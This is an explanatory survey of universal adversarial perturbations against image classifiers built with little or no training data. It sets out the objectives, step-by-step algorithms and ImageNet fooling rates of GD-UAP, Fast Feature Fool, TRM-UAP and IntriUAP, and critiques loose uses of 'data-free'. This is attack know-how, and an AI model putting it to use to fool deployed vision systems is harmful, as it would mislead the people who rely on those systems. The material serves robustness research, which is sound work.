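# Adversarial attacks with partial knowledge of a model's training data

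## What can an attacker know about a model's training data?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". Engineers build one by training a neural network on a large collection of labelled images, the training data. They adjust the network's internal numbers, the weights, until its labels mostly match the given ones. An adversarial attack alters an image slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the trained classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the best-known case, in which the network GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph of a panda but, with high confidence, labels a copy with faint noise added as a gibbon.

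The attacker usually computes that noise from the network's weights, and often also from images like those in its training data. Some attackers have those images, some know only rough facts about them, and some have neither.

### How a small change alters a prediction

An image classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the list has 150,528 entries. The classifier passes these through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous ones. Most of the research on this subject uses convolutional networks, whose main layers slide small filters across the image. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) adopts the usual view that the convolutional layers extract features and a few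 final layers classify them. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, and a step called softmax turns the logits into confidences that add up to one.

A prediction depends on the gap m between the logits of the winning class and the runner-up. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the algebra for closing this gap. For small changes to the image, the network is almost linear, so each entry i of the image has an influence wᵢ, the amount by which m shrinks when that entry rises by one. A change δ flips the label once w·δ ≥ m. The shortest such change is δ* = (m/‖w‖²)w, which moves every entry in proportion to its influence.

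An example with invented numbers shows why the change can be so faint. Suppose that raising any one entry by 1 unit shifts the gap by only 0.00001, up for some entries and down for others. Moving all 150,528 entries by 10 units, each in the direction that helps the attacker, shifts the gap by about 15, which is more than enough to overturn a lead of 6. If the directions were random, the shift would be only about 0.04, because the effects would mostly cancel. Nearly all of the attacker's advantage therefore comes from knowing the directions, which anyone with the weights can calculate for a given image.

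### One pattern for most images

The influences differ from image to image, so an attack of this kind has to start afresh for each one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single pattern can do the job for most images. If f(x) is the label that a classifier gives to image x, a universal adversarial perturbation is a fixed pattern δ such that

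f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for most images x, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i.

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is usually 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, or 10/255 if pixels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The largest pixel value in an average test image is about 250 on the 0 to 255 scale.

A single pattern seems able to change a network's labels on many images because those images share weak spots. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the shortest label-changing perturbation for each of many images, and these perturbations lay largely in a small set of shared directions. On the network CaffeNet, a random pattern built from the 100 strongest of these directions changed the label of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random pattern of the same length that was not restricted to those directions. The weak spots therefore depend to a good extent on the network rather than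 on any one image, which makes it at least plausible that an attacker could find them with few images or none.

The standard score is the fooling rate, the percentage of test images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation:

fooling rate = 100 × (number of test images with f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)) / (number of test images).

The formula for the fooling rate does not use the true label. For example, a classifier might label seven of ten photographs correctly and three wrongly. Adding the perturbation changes five of the seven correct labels. Of the other three photographs, one gets a different wrong label, one gets the right label by chance, and one keeps its label. Seven of the ten labels have changed, so the fooling rate is 70%, although accuracy has fallen only from 70% to 30%. Mopuri and colleagues defend this convention by arguing that the score should measure the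 change in a model's output, so that a poor but stable classifier gets credit for its stability. Other parts of the field count differently. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on models with hidden weights, define success against the true label and note that evaluations start from correctly labelled images. In the example, that would give five out of seven, or 71%.

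Most published fooling rates are measured on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks did not train on these images. Mopuri and colleagues tested random noise, with each entry of the perturbation drawn between −10 and 10, on six convolutional networks from the mid-2010s. They measured fooling rates of 12.9% on CaffeNet, 12.6% on VGG-F, 10.3% on GoogLeNet, 9.0% on ResNet-152, 8.6% on VGG-16 and 8.4% on VGG-19. An attack with a 30% fooling rate on one of these networks therefore beats random noise by only about 20 points.

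The fooling rate also depends heavily on the budget, so two rates are comparable only when their budgets match. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) ran one attack on the network ResNet-50 and got a fooling rate of 66.4% with a budget of 8, 77.6% with 10 and 94.9% with 16.

### Knowing the model and knowing the data

In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) split an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features the system uses as input, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. For image classifiers, the features are the pixels, so the remaining parts are knowledge of the data and knowledge of the model (its learning algorithm and parameters).

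In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, the rates of change behind the influences above. In a transfer attack the target's weights are hidden. The attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and then uses it against the target in the hope that the two have similar weaknesses. The fooling rate has the same formula, with the target's labels in place of the surrogate's. (An attacker who can send the hidden model many queries has further options, which form a literature of their own.)

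An attacker can have access to a model's weights but not its training data, or the reverse. Someone who downloads a published model may have all of its weights but none of its training images. Someone who attacks a commercial service without access to the weights may still have the training images, if they guess correctly that its makers used a public dataset.

The term "black-box" is not always used consistently with regard to training data. Mopuri and colleagues write that a black-box attacker normally lacks both the target network and a large training dataset, so they call the 2016 attack, which assumed known training data, only "semi white-box". Yet their own black-box results come from surrogates trained on the same dataset as the targets. Suya and colleagues instead classify such attacks by the data used to train the surrogate. Under their scheme, an attacker who has no images but has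 a surrogate trained on the target's dataset counts as having data of the highest quality but zero quantity. This is sensible because a network's weights carry information about the images it was trained on, so a transfer attack "without data" may still depend heavily on the training data.

### From nothing to the full training set

Knowledge of the data comes in degrees. Arranged by how closely the attacker's material resembles the training set, they are these:

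- Nothing. The attacker works from the model's weights alone, which makes this a no-data attack.
- Pixel statistics. The attacker knows the average pixel value of the training images and the range the values span, and supplies them to the attack as random noise with those statistics. This is the range prior.
- Artificial images. A computer draws patterns, such as jigsaws of coloured blocks, that imitate some statistics of photographs.
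- Class structure. The attacker uses the classes that the model distinguishes. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) this takes the form of class impressions: the attacker starts from a noisy image and adjusts its pixels until the model assigns it confidently to a chosen class.
- A proxy dataset. The attacker has real images from some other source. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) makes the case that these need not show any object from the model's own classes.
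- A few training images. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) includes tests with as few as 50, five from each of ten classes.
- The full set, or a large sample of it. This is a full-data attack.

Everything between the two ends is a partial-knowledge attack.

Even attackers at the bottom of this scale know something about the training data. Biggio and Roli point out that a supposed zero-knowledge attacker knows what the system is for, so if a network tells animals apart, the attacker knows its makers trained it on pictures of animals. A white-box attacker can also read the number of classes from the size of the last layer.

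The order also doesn't match how hard the material is to get. Class impressions are halfway up the scale, but anyone with the model's weights can make them, whereas someone has to disclose the exact average of the training pixels.

The term "full data" is also imprecise. The standard example of an attack with full data is by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who computed their perturbations on 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class and under 1% of the collection. Suya and colleagues distinguish little data from ample data by whether the attacker has enough images to train a decent model.

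They also found that none of the attacks they surveyed assumed an attacker with many images that had little or no overlap with the target's training data. They thought this was perhaps the most realistic situation, since anyone can gather loosely similar pictures from the internet. Liu and colleagues have since designed an attack that uses unrelated auxiliary data and a reference model whose architecture and training data differ from the target's.

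### What "data-free" covers

Papers on universal perturbations often describe an attack as "data-free", and the term covers most of this scale. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) uses "data-independent" for techniques that use no images. Under a similar rule in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, the attacker gets the model's architecture and parameters but no data samples. Class impressions are allowed because they are generated from the model.

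*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) uses "data-free" more loosely, to mean independent of the original training dataset. Its table of data-free methods includes one that computes its perturbation on jigsaw images and another that uses COCO, a large collection of ordinary photographs. On VGG-16, the COCO method has a fooling rate of 92.2%, compared with 47.1% for the earliest data-free attack, which computed its perturbation without any images. These two methods also optimise different things, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the images, but a reader who sees both under one heading could easily miss that their inputs differed. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists proxy data, artificial data and no data as separate options in its text, but its summary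 table gives all three the same mark because the column records only whether a method needs the source data.

An attack described as data-free can still use some knowledge of the data. Mopuri and colleagues present their attack, GD-UAP, as working without any knowledge of the data distribution. They then add the range prior, which contains pixel statistics but no images, and report an average gain of about 10 points. They describe the result as "still being data-free".

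Both versions also use photographs to decide when to stop. During optimisation, the program periodically adds the current perturbation to 1,000 images from Pascal VOC, a dataset unrelated to the target's training set, and measures the fooling rate. It stops when the rate no longer improves and keeps the best perturbation. The photographs never influence the direction of an update, but they determine which perturbation is kept. Mopuri and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that any attacker could find 1,000 unrelated images. That is surely true, but the stopping rule still assumes knowledge at the level of a proxy dataset.

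| Attack described as data-free | What computes the perturbation | What else the attacker uses | Level of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP, basic version (Mopuri and colleagues) | The weights alone | 1,000 unrelated photographs, for stopping | Nothing, with a proxy dataset for stopping |
| GD-UAP with the range prior (Mopuri and colleagues) | Noise with the training data's mean and range | The same photographs | Pixel statistics, with a proxy dataset for stopping |
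| *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* | Class impressions | | Class structure |
| Jigsaw entry in the survey by Zhang and colleagues | Jigsaw images | | Artificial images |
| COCO entry in the same survey | Real photographs | | Proxy dataset |
| PSP-UAP (Lee and colleagues) | Random noise and crops of the perturbation itself | 1,000 ImageNet training images, for tuning | Artificial images at most, with a few training images for tuning |

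The method in the last row is the most recent, and it relies indirectly on the training set itself. Lee and colleagues define a data-free perturbation as one made solely from random noise, without data priors. But their method has several adjustable settings, such as how far to rotate or enlarge the noise, and they chose them by testing on 1,000 images from ImageNet's training set. This probably helped only a little, since they report stable results over a wide range of values. When they fixed one setting, a temperature used to weight the samples, at the same value for five networks instead of tuning it for each, the average fooling rate never fell by more than about 2.4 points.

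## How can an attack work with no data at all?

An attacker with images can search for a perturbation that changes the labels the network gives them. Without images, the attacker can still feed any input to the network and read the activations in every layer. A no-data attack therefore needs a goal that it can measure from activations alone, and a perturbation that meets this goal must also change the labels of photographs.

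*Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) describes what the survey by Zhang and colleagues lists as the earliest data-free attack. Its over-firing objective is to find the perturbation that, fed to the network on its own, makes the convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible. Each filter produces a large activation wherever the input contains the pattern it matches, such as an edge or a texture. A perturbation that activates many filters should, when added to a photograph, drown out the activations from the photograph's own content. The next layer then computes its features from corrupted ones, and the errors accumulate on the way to the output.

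### The objective

After each convolution, most of these networks apply a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Fast Feature Fool takes the average of the numbers that come out of this step in layer i when the perturbation δ is the only input. Writing that average as aᵢ(δ), and K for the number of layers, the attack minimises

Loss = −log( a₁(δ) × a₂(δ) × … × a_K(δ) ), with every entry of δ between −10 and 10.

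GD-UAP, the 2018 successor, keeps this form but replaces each average with the norm ‖lᵢ(δ)‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared activations in layer i:

Loss = −log( ‖l₁(δ)‖₂ × ‖l₂(δ)‖₂ × … × ‖l_K(δ)‖₂ ).

The norm gives more weight to a few very large activations than the average does. Activations of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same average as 0, 0, 0 and 8, but their norms are 4 and 8. When Mopuri and colleagues supplied real training images to both versions, the norm raised the fooling rate by 3.2 points on CaffeNet, 5.1 on VGG-16 and 1.3 on ResNet-152. These gains are fairly small, and most of the idea was already in the 2017 paper.

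A toy network with two layers shows why the loss multiplies the layers together. Suppose their norms are 3 and 4, so that the product is 12 and the loss is −log 12, or about −2.48. Raising the smaller norm by 1 gives 4 × 4 = 16, while raising the larger one by 1 gives only 3 × 5 = 15. Raising either of them by half gives 18. The loss therefore rewards proportional growth, and it rewards it equally in every layer. (The logarithm of the product is log 3 + log 4, and the slope of each term is one divided by the norm.)

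An update that raised the second norm from 4 to 6 and cut the first from 3 to 1.5 would increase the sum of the norms from 7 to 7.5 but reduce their product from 12 to 9. Activations in real networks can differ in scale from layer to layer, so an attack that maximised the sum could act mostly on whichever layer has the largest values. Mopuri and Garg tried other ways of combining the layers, including the sum, and found that the product gave stronger perturbations.

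Both attacks leave out the final classifying layers, and in more complex networks they also skip some of the convolutions. GoogLeNet consists largely of blocks with several convolutions side by side, and ResNet-152 of residual blocks, which add their input back to their output. In these networks, GD-UAP measures activations only at the end of each block and at the convolutions outside the blocks. Mopuri and colleagues found that also including the inner layers gave perturbations of about the same strength.

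### The algorithm

GD-UAP computes a perturbation in six steps:

1. Draw every entry of δ at random between −10 and 10.
2. Feed δ alone to the network and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and move δ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. Clip δ to the budget, which means setting any entry above 10 to 10 and any entry below −10 to −10.
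5. If δ has saturated, divide all of it by two.
6. Every few hundred rounds, check the fooling rate on the unrelated photographs, and stop once it no longer improves. Otherwise return to step 2.

The fifth step deals with a side effect of the fourth. The loss has no lowest value, so the updates keep pushing the entries of δ away from zero, and most soon sit at 10 or −10. An update that would take an entry from 10 to 10.1 then has no effect, because clipping returns it to 10. Halving δ keeps its pattern but brings every entry within 5 of zero, which gives later updates room to change it. Fast Feature Fool halves δ on a fixed schedule, every 300 rounds. GD-UAP tracks the share of entries that have reached the limit and halves δ only when that share has almost stopped growing. Mopuri and colleagues argue that the fixed schedule does harm late in the process, when 300 rounds may be too few for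 the entries to grow back to the limit.

These attacks take little computing time. On a single graphics card, Fast Feature Fool needed 54 seconds for CaffeNet and 128 seconds for GoogLeNet. The 2016 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took 66 minutes for CaffeNet and nearly four hours for GoogLeNet. This speed has kept the method in use, including for purposes other than attacks. *LymphNode* (2026) describes a plug-in that stops unauthorised people from using a model. The plug-in locks the model with a perturbation that saturates its features, computed with GD-UAP's objective because stronger methods usually need a lot of training data.

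### Which networks resisted

With no data, GD-UAP's fooling rates were 85.96% on VGG-F, 84.88% on CaffeNet, 58.62% on GoogLeNet, 45.47% on VGG-16, 40.68% on VGG-19 and 29.78% on ResNet-152. The attack did much better than random noise on every network, though the margin on ResNet-152 was only 21 points.

The 2018 refinements in GD-UAP helped on only some networks. Compared with Fast Feature Fool, GD-UAP gained about 4 points on each of the two small networks and 2 on GoogLeNet, but lost 1.6 on VGG-16 and 2.9 on VGG-19.

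Depth alone does not explain the spread. The attack easily fooled CaffeNet and VGG-F, which have five convolutional layers each, and worked least well on ResNet-152, which has about 150. But it worked better on GoogLeNet than on VGG-16 or VGG-19, even though GoogLeNet has more layers than either.

The search may have caused part of the 40-point gap. When Mopuri and Garg started from the finished perturbation for VGG-F instead of random noise, the fooling rates on GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 rose by 2.2 to 2.5 points. The searches that started from random noise had evidently settled on perturbations that weren't the best available, but this gain explains little of the gap.

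Networks also differ in how much they amplify a small change. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, measured this with the Jacobian matrix of a hidden layer, which records how much each activation changes when each pixel changes slightly. The matrix's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which the layer can magnify a small perturbation, and the matching singular vector is the perturbation it magnifies most. They computed these vectors for several layers using 64 photographs, then tried them as universal perturbations. Across the four layers listed for each network, the singular values ranged from 16 to 139 in ResNet-50 (a smaller relative of ResNet-152), from 785 to 3,064 in VGG-19, and from 1,166 to 6,283 in VGG-16. The best fooling rates were 44%, 60% and 52%, respectively.

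The network that amplified least was the hardest to fool, which fits the idea that ResNets resist because their layers magnify less. The singular values don't explain much else. VGG-16 has larger values than VGG-19 in the layers listed, yet the attack did worse on VGG-16. Within VGG-16, the layer with a value of 6,283 gave a fooling rate of 50%, and the layer with a value of 1,166 gave 52%. Khrulkov and Oseledets note that a larger singular value doesn't necessarily mean a better attack. They found that layers near the input tended to give better perturbations than layers near the output, and later attacks used this pattern.

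ResNet-152 was already vulnerable to universal perturbations in 2018, but maximising the activations from δ alone was a poor way to find effective ones. The 2016 attack, computed on training images, had a fooling rate of 84.0% on ResNet-152, and GD-UAP's objective reached 66.7% when given training images. Lee and colleagues later reached 85.65% with PSP-UAP, which also maximises activations but doesn't rely on δ alone.

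### Why over-firing changes labels

Large activations for δ alone don't guarantee anything about δ added to a photograph. Mopuri and colleagues checked the connection on VGG-16 by measuring how far the perturbation moves the features of real images. For an image x, the relative change in layer i is

‖lᵢ(x + δ) − lᵢ(x)‖₂ / ‖lᵢ(x)‖₂.

The change in the features grew steadily from the first layers to the last, as expected if damage accumulates. At the input to the final classifying layer, the no-data perturbation moved the features by an average of 0.87 times their own length over 1,000 images. Perturbations computed with more knowledge of the data moved them further and had higher fooling rates. With training images, the shift was 3.17 and the fooling rate 77.77%, compared with 45.47% for the no-data version. The shift given for random noise, 0.0006, is hard to believe, because noise changes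 8.6% of labels and so small a shift could hardly change any.

Mopuri and colleagues tested and rejected the simplest explanation, which is that the network treats image and perturbation separately and adds the results. If that were true, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + f(δ), where f now stands for the features in the last convolutional layer, and a large f(δ) would shift the features of every photograph by the same large amount. But the length of the actual shift, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂, was not close to ‖f(δ)‖₂.

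ReLU alone can make a unit's activation for an image plus a perturbation differ from the sum of its activations for each, because the perturbation's effect depends on what the image contributes to the unit. If the image contributes −5 and the perturbation 3, the perturbation on its own gives an activation of 3, but the two together give −2, which ReLU turns into 0, the same as for the image alone. If the image contributes 5 and the perturbation −3, the perturbation on its own gives 0, but adding it to the image lowers the activation from 5 to 2.

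Mopuri and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two lengths and concluded that the attack exploits this correlation. It is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because they took the measurements at successive points while optimising a perturbation for one network. Both lengths would tend to grow as the perturbation gets stronger, so they would rise together under almost any mechanism. The correlation shows that a larger response to δ goes with a larger disturbance of real images, but not why.

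*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) offers a fuller explanation, starting from the odd fact that a universal perturbation gives most images the same wrong label. One perturbation for VGG-16, computed on real images, had a fooling rate of 97.4% and made the model label 90.1% of all images "brain coral". Random noise that changed 42.7% of the labels produced "brain coral" for only 0.1% of the images, the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. This result counts against an earlier explanation, that such a label covers an unusually large region of the space of possible images.

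They then fed the perturbation alone to the network. The classes with the largest logits were almost the same as the top classes for perturbed photographs, in nearly the same order. In effect, the network was classifying the perturbation and mostly ignoring the photograph. To see where this happens, they measured the cosine similarity of activations, which is close to 1 when two sets of activations have the same pattern and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The activations for a perturbed photograph were more like those for the original photograph in the first few layers, but much more like those for the perturbation in most later layers, especially the deepest.

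This fits over-firing well. Maximising the network's response to δ increases δ's influence relative to that of any image it is added to, and the disturbance would grow with depth, as it does, if δ gradually came to dominate the response. Zhang and colleagues report that GD-UAP's perturbations behave in much the same way, although the response to the perturbed image resembles the response to the perturbation alone less strongly in the last few layers. They suggest that this is because GD-UAP spreads its optimisation over all the layers.

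A larger response to the perturbation δ doesn't fully explain an attack's success, though. Optimising directly for agreement between the output for δ and the output for the perturbed image gave a fooling rate of 80.2% on ResNet-152. Pushing the output away from the original image's output gave 90.2%. Both attacks used training images. The dominance of the perturbation therefore looks more like a common by-product of successful attacks than the best objective.

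### TRM-UAP: a ratio over the early layers

Later attacks still disturbed features but changed what they maximised. Zhang and colleagues mention in their survey a "dilate loss" from 2019, which also enlarges activations. Liu, Feng and colleagues made a bigger change in *TRM-UAP* (2023), altering both the quantity they maximised and the layers they used.

GD-UAP measures the norm of activations after ReLU, so a unit whose value before ReLU is negative contributes nothing and has no gradient. Suppose the values in a layer before ReLU are 3, 4, −0.1 and −2. GD-UAP's norm is 5, and moving −0.1 to −0.05 leaves it at 5, so the objective doesn't reward raising that unit even though it is close to firing. TRM-UAP splits the values before ReLU into a positive part, here 3 and 4, and a negative part, −0.1 and −2. It tries to maximise the ratio of the positive part's norm to the negative part's by increasing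 the first and decreasing the second. A unit at −0.1 can then cross zero, after which the attack can increase it like the other positive values.

The other change is to drop the deeper layers. Writing Cᵢ⁺ and Cᵢ⁻ for the two parts in layer i, the attack maximises

Σ log‖Cᵢ⁺(δ)‖₂ over layers 1 to p, minus α × Σ log‖Cᵢ⁻(δ)‖₂ over layers 1 to q.

The numbers p and q set how many layers count for each part, and α, between 0.5 and 1.5 in the experiments, sets the weight of the negative part. If p covers every layer and q is zero, the formula is the same as GD-UAP's. Liu and colleagues treat early and deep layers differently because, they say, early layers extract generic features, such as edges, whereas deep layers respond to patterns specific to certain objects. They chose p, q and α separately for each network.

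| Network | Layers kept, positive part | Layers kept, negative part | Fooling rate, GD-UAP (rerun) | Fooling rate, TRM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 20% | 85.24% | 93.53% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 70% | 90.01% | 94.30% |
| VGG-19 | 80% | 80% | 87.34% | 91.35% |
| GoogLeNet | 60% | 70% | 45.87% | 85.32% |
| ResNet-152 | 30% | 20% | 45.96% | 67.46% |

The gains are largest on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, where the attack also discards many layers. TRM-UAP averages 86.39%. The paper lists an average of 64.65% for GD-UAP, but GD-UAP's five rates average 70.88%, the figure that Lee and colleagues give, so the real improvement is 15.5 points, not 21.7. Much of that improvement comes from the negative part, without which perturbations computed on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet lost roughly 8 to 18 points.

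An experiment on VGG-16 supports the preference for early layers and is consistent with the dominance account. The network labeled a perturbation computed on the first 80% of its layers "theater curtain", and it most often gave the same label to photographs with that perturbation added. It labeled a perturbation computed on the last 20% "obelisk" but most often labeled the photographs "brass", so when only the late layers were over-fired, the perturbation's own label no longer determined the outcome.

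The formula above contains only δ, but in every round the program feeds the network δ together with artificial images, which are either Gaussian noise or jigsaws with blurred edges. The images start simple and become more complex, because the optimisation has trouble converging if it starts with complex ones. TRM-UAP uses no photographs to compute its updates, but it is an attack with artificial images on the scale in the previous section. It also uses a substitute dataset to decide when to stop.

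These inputs probably matter as much as the formula on some networks. Liu and colleagues reran GD-UAP in the same set-up as their own attack, and its fooling rate on VGG-16 was 90.01%, about double the 45.47% with δ alone. On GoogLeNet it dropped from 58.62% to 45.87%. The rerun used different software and perhaps different copies of the weights, so the inputs can't explain all of these changes. The ranking of the networks also changed, with the VGGs now among the easiest to fool and GoogLeNet level with ResNet-152. GoogLeNet was easier to fool than VGG-16 in 2018 but harder to fool in 2023, and any explanation of the earlier result would have to account for this reversal.

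### IntriUAP: the most sensitive direction of each layer

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, start from a theorem about amplification. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. ReLU has a constant of 1, since it never moves two numbers further apart, and so does max-pooling, a step that keeps the largest number in each small patch. The other steps in these networks are linear once training is over. That includes convolution, which one can write as multiplication by a very large matrix, and batch normalisation, which by then only rescales and shifts each channel. It follows that

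Lipschitz constant of the network ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_n‖,

where ‖W_k‖ is the largest singular value of the k-th linear layer. Any amplification of a perturbation must come from the linear layers, and for each of them the attacker can compute the direction vₖ that it stretches most. This takes only the weights, whereas the Jacobian matrices of Khrulkov and Oseledets depend on images.

Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 0.5. A perturbation of length 1 in the first input comes out with length 3, and the same perturbation in the second comes out with length 0.5. The layer's largest singular value is 3, and its most sensitive direction is the first input. If the next layer's largest singular value is 2, the two layers together can stretch a perturbation at most sixfold, and only if the first layer's output points along the second layer's most sensitive direction.

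In general no single perturbation lines up with every layer, so the attack, called IntriUAP, looks for a compromise. If δₖ is the perturbation by the time it arrives at linear layer k, IntriUAP maximises

|⟨δ₁, v₁⟩| + |⟨δ₂, v₂⟩| + … + |⟨δ_n, v_n⟩|,

where ⟨δₖ, vₖ⟩ is the inner product, which grows both with the size of δₖ and with how well it lines up with vₖ. The rest resembles GD-UAP: compute the gradient, update the perturbation, clip it to 10.

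The theorem motivates this objective but does not prove that it works. It gives an upper limit on amplification, and a real perturbation may be amplified far less because ReLU can remove much of the signal. The theorem also concerns only the size of the change in the output, while the label changes only if the logits shift in a suitable direction.

There is a further gap between the derivation and the attack. Yan and Tian write the perturbation that leaves layer k as Wₖ(xₖ + δₖ) − Wₖxₖ = Wₖδₖ, where xₖ is the background input to that layer. The background cancels, so it seems not to matter what the attacker feeds in alongside the perturbation. Their results show that it matters a lot:

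| Background input (pixels scaled from 0 to 1) | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet mean and range | 91.60% | 60.42% | 93.40% | 92.14% | 65.47% | 80.6% |
| Gaussian noise, mean 0.45 | 92.61% | 47.80% | 86.03% | 82.00% | 50.50% | 71.8% |
| Uniform noise from 0.40 to 0.60 | 92.58% | 45.56% | 80.40% | 81.56% | 48.00% | 69.6% |

The likely reason is ReLU again. The background decides which units are active, and therefore which parts of the perturbation reach the next layer.

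The paper's headline rates for GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 come from the top row, so they rely on pixel statistics of the training data. IntriUAP uses no image samples, as the paper claims, but in that form it is a partial-knowledge attack. Even the Gaussian version is not entirely free of information about the data, because 0.45 is almost exactly the average pixel value of ImageNet. Anyone could guess uniform noise centred on mid-grey, and it still fools AlexNet as well as the versions that use such information. Yan and Tian describe their results as the best among data-free methods, but they don't compare them with TRM-UAP, whose rates are higher on three of the five networks, by 25 points on GoogLeNet.

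IntriUAP can work even when the attacker has only part of the network. Its objective never uses the final output, so an attacker with only the first few layers can add up fewer terms. According to the abstract, the success rate drops by only 4% when half of the linear layers are unavailable. That holds for AlexNet, which fell from 94.03% to 90.01%, and for GoogLeNet, which fell from 60.43% to 56.20%. But the rate dropped by 14 points on VGG-19, to 78.62%, and by 26 points on VGG-16, to 67.10%. With three quarters of the layers, the rates for all four networks stayed within 2 points of the full result.

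These losses agree quite well with the layers that TRM-UAP keeps. On the two VGG networks, TRM-UAP works best with 70% to 80% of the layers, and IntriUAP does nearly as well with 75% of them as with all, but much worse with 50%. On GoogLeNet, TRM-UAP drops 40% of the layers from the positive part, and IntriUAP does nearly as well with half of the layers as with all. These two attacks have different objectives, but both suggest that a perturbation has most of its effect in the early and middle layers.

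## How much does knowing the mean and range of pixel values add?

In the no-data version of GD-UAP, the perturbation is the network's only input, so every value that reaches the first layer lies between −10 and 10. When the attacker later uses the perturbation, it is added to a photograph whose values run from 0 to 255. Mopuri and colleagues saw this mismatch as a weakness in their attack. The photograph is a signal roughly ten times as strong as the perturbation, and a pattern that produces large activations by itself may do little when added to a photograph. Their remedy, the range prior, is to add random noise with the typical brightness of the training images to the perturbation while computing it.

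The mismatch weakens the attack because of the ReLU step. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a perturbation can add 4 to one unit in a layer or 3 to another, but not both. With no background, a search that maximises the over-firing objective would pick the 4. But if photographs usually put the first unit at −60 and the second at 60, adding 4 to the first only raises it to −56. ReLU turns both −60 and −56 into 0, so the change has no effect on those photographs. Adding 3 to the second unit would have raised its activation from 60 to 63.

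### The noise and the new loss

The range prior replaces δ in the loss with d + δ, where d is an image made of noise:

Loss = −Σ log( ‖l₁(d + δ)‖₂ × ‖l₂(d + δ)‖₂ × … × ‖l_K(d + δ)‖₂ ), with every entry of δ between −10 and 10.

The sum is over the noise images, whose pixel values follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The distribution's mean μ is the mean pixel value of the training data, and its standard deviation σ is set so that 99.9% of the values fall between 0 and 255.

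For a mean of 120, σ is about 38. The lower limit, 0, is 120/38 = 3.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the upper limit, 255, is 135/38 = 3.55 above it. A normal distribution has about 0.08% of its values beyond the first point and 0.02% beyond the second, which leaves 99.9% in between. About two thirds of the entries lie between 82 and 158. The perturbation can move each of them by at most 10, or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

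This calculation also shows that the mean is the only fact about the training data the attacker needs to generate the noise, because the limits 0 and 255 come from the standard image format and σ follows from those limits and the mean. Weng and colleagues describe the prior as the mean and sigma "computed from the training dataset", which makes it sound more informative than it is. The mean is often public, because many networks subtract it from every input and their makers have to tell users its value.

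The program makes a single sheet of noise twice the size of the input, takes random crops from it, and blurs and rotates them. If the sheet is twice as wide and twice as high, a crop of 224 by 224 pixels has 225 × 225 = 50,625 possible positions, so the network rarely receives the same background twice. Patches of independent random pixels all have much the same statistics, so cropping hardly changes the noise, but blurring does. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours, for example, would cut the standard deviation from 38 to about 13 and make adjacent pixels similar, as they are in photographs. The noise therefore has some smoothness as well as the right mean and range.

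The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. Later attacks, such as TRM-UAP, kept this structure and varied the background. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a perturbation that protects pictures from unwanted editing by image generators. Its objective is different, but when no photographs are available, the method also computes the perturbation on Gaussian noise or jigsaws. Real photographs can make the protection stronger.

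### Six networks, three kinds of input

Mopuri and colleagues tested the over-firing objective with no prior, with the range prior and with real training images. They kept the other settings fixed, so the differences between these three versions come from the input. The table also gives the fooling rates of the 2016 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which uses training images and a label-changing objective.

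| Network | No prior | Range prior | Gain from the range prior (points) | Training images | 2016 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 84.88% | 87.02% | 2.1 | 91.54% | 93.1% |
| VGG-F | 85.96% | 91.81% | 5.9 | 92.64% | 93.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.62% | 71.44% | 12.8 | 83.54% | 78.5% |
| VGG-16 | 45.47% | 63.08% | 17.6 | 77.77% | 77.8% |
| VGG-19 | 40.68% | 64.67% | 24.0 | 75.51% | 80.8% |
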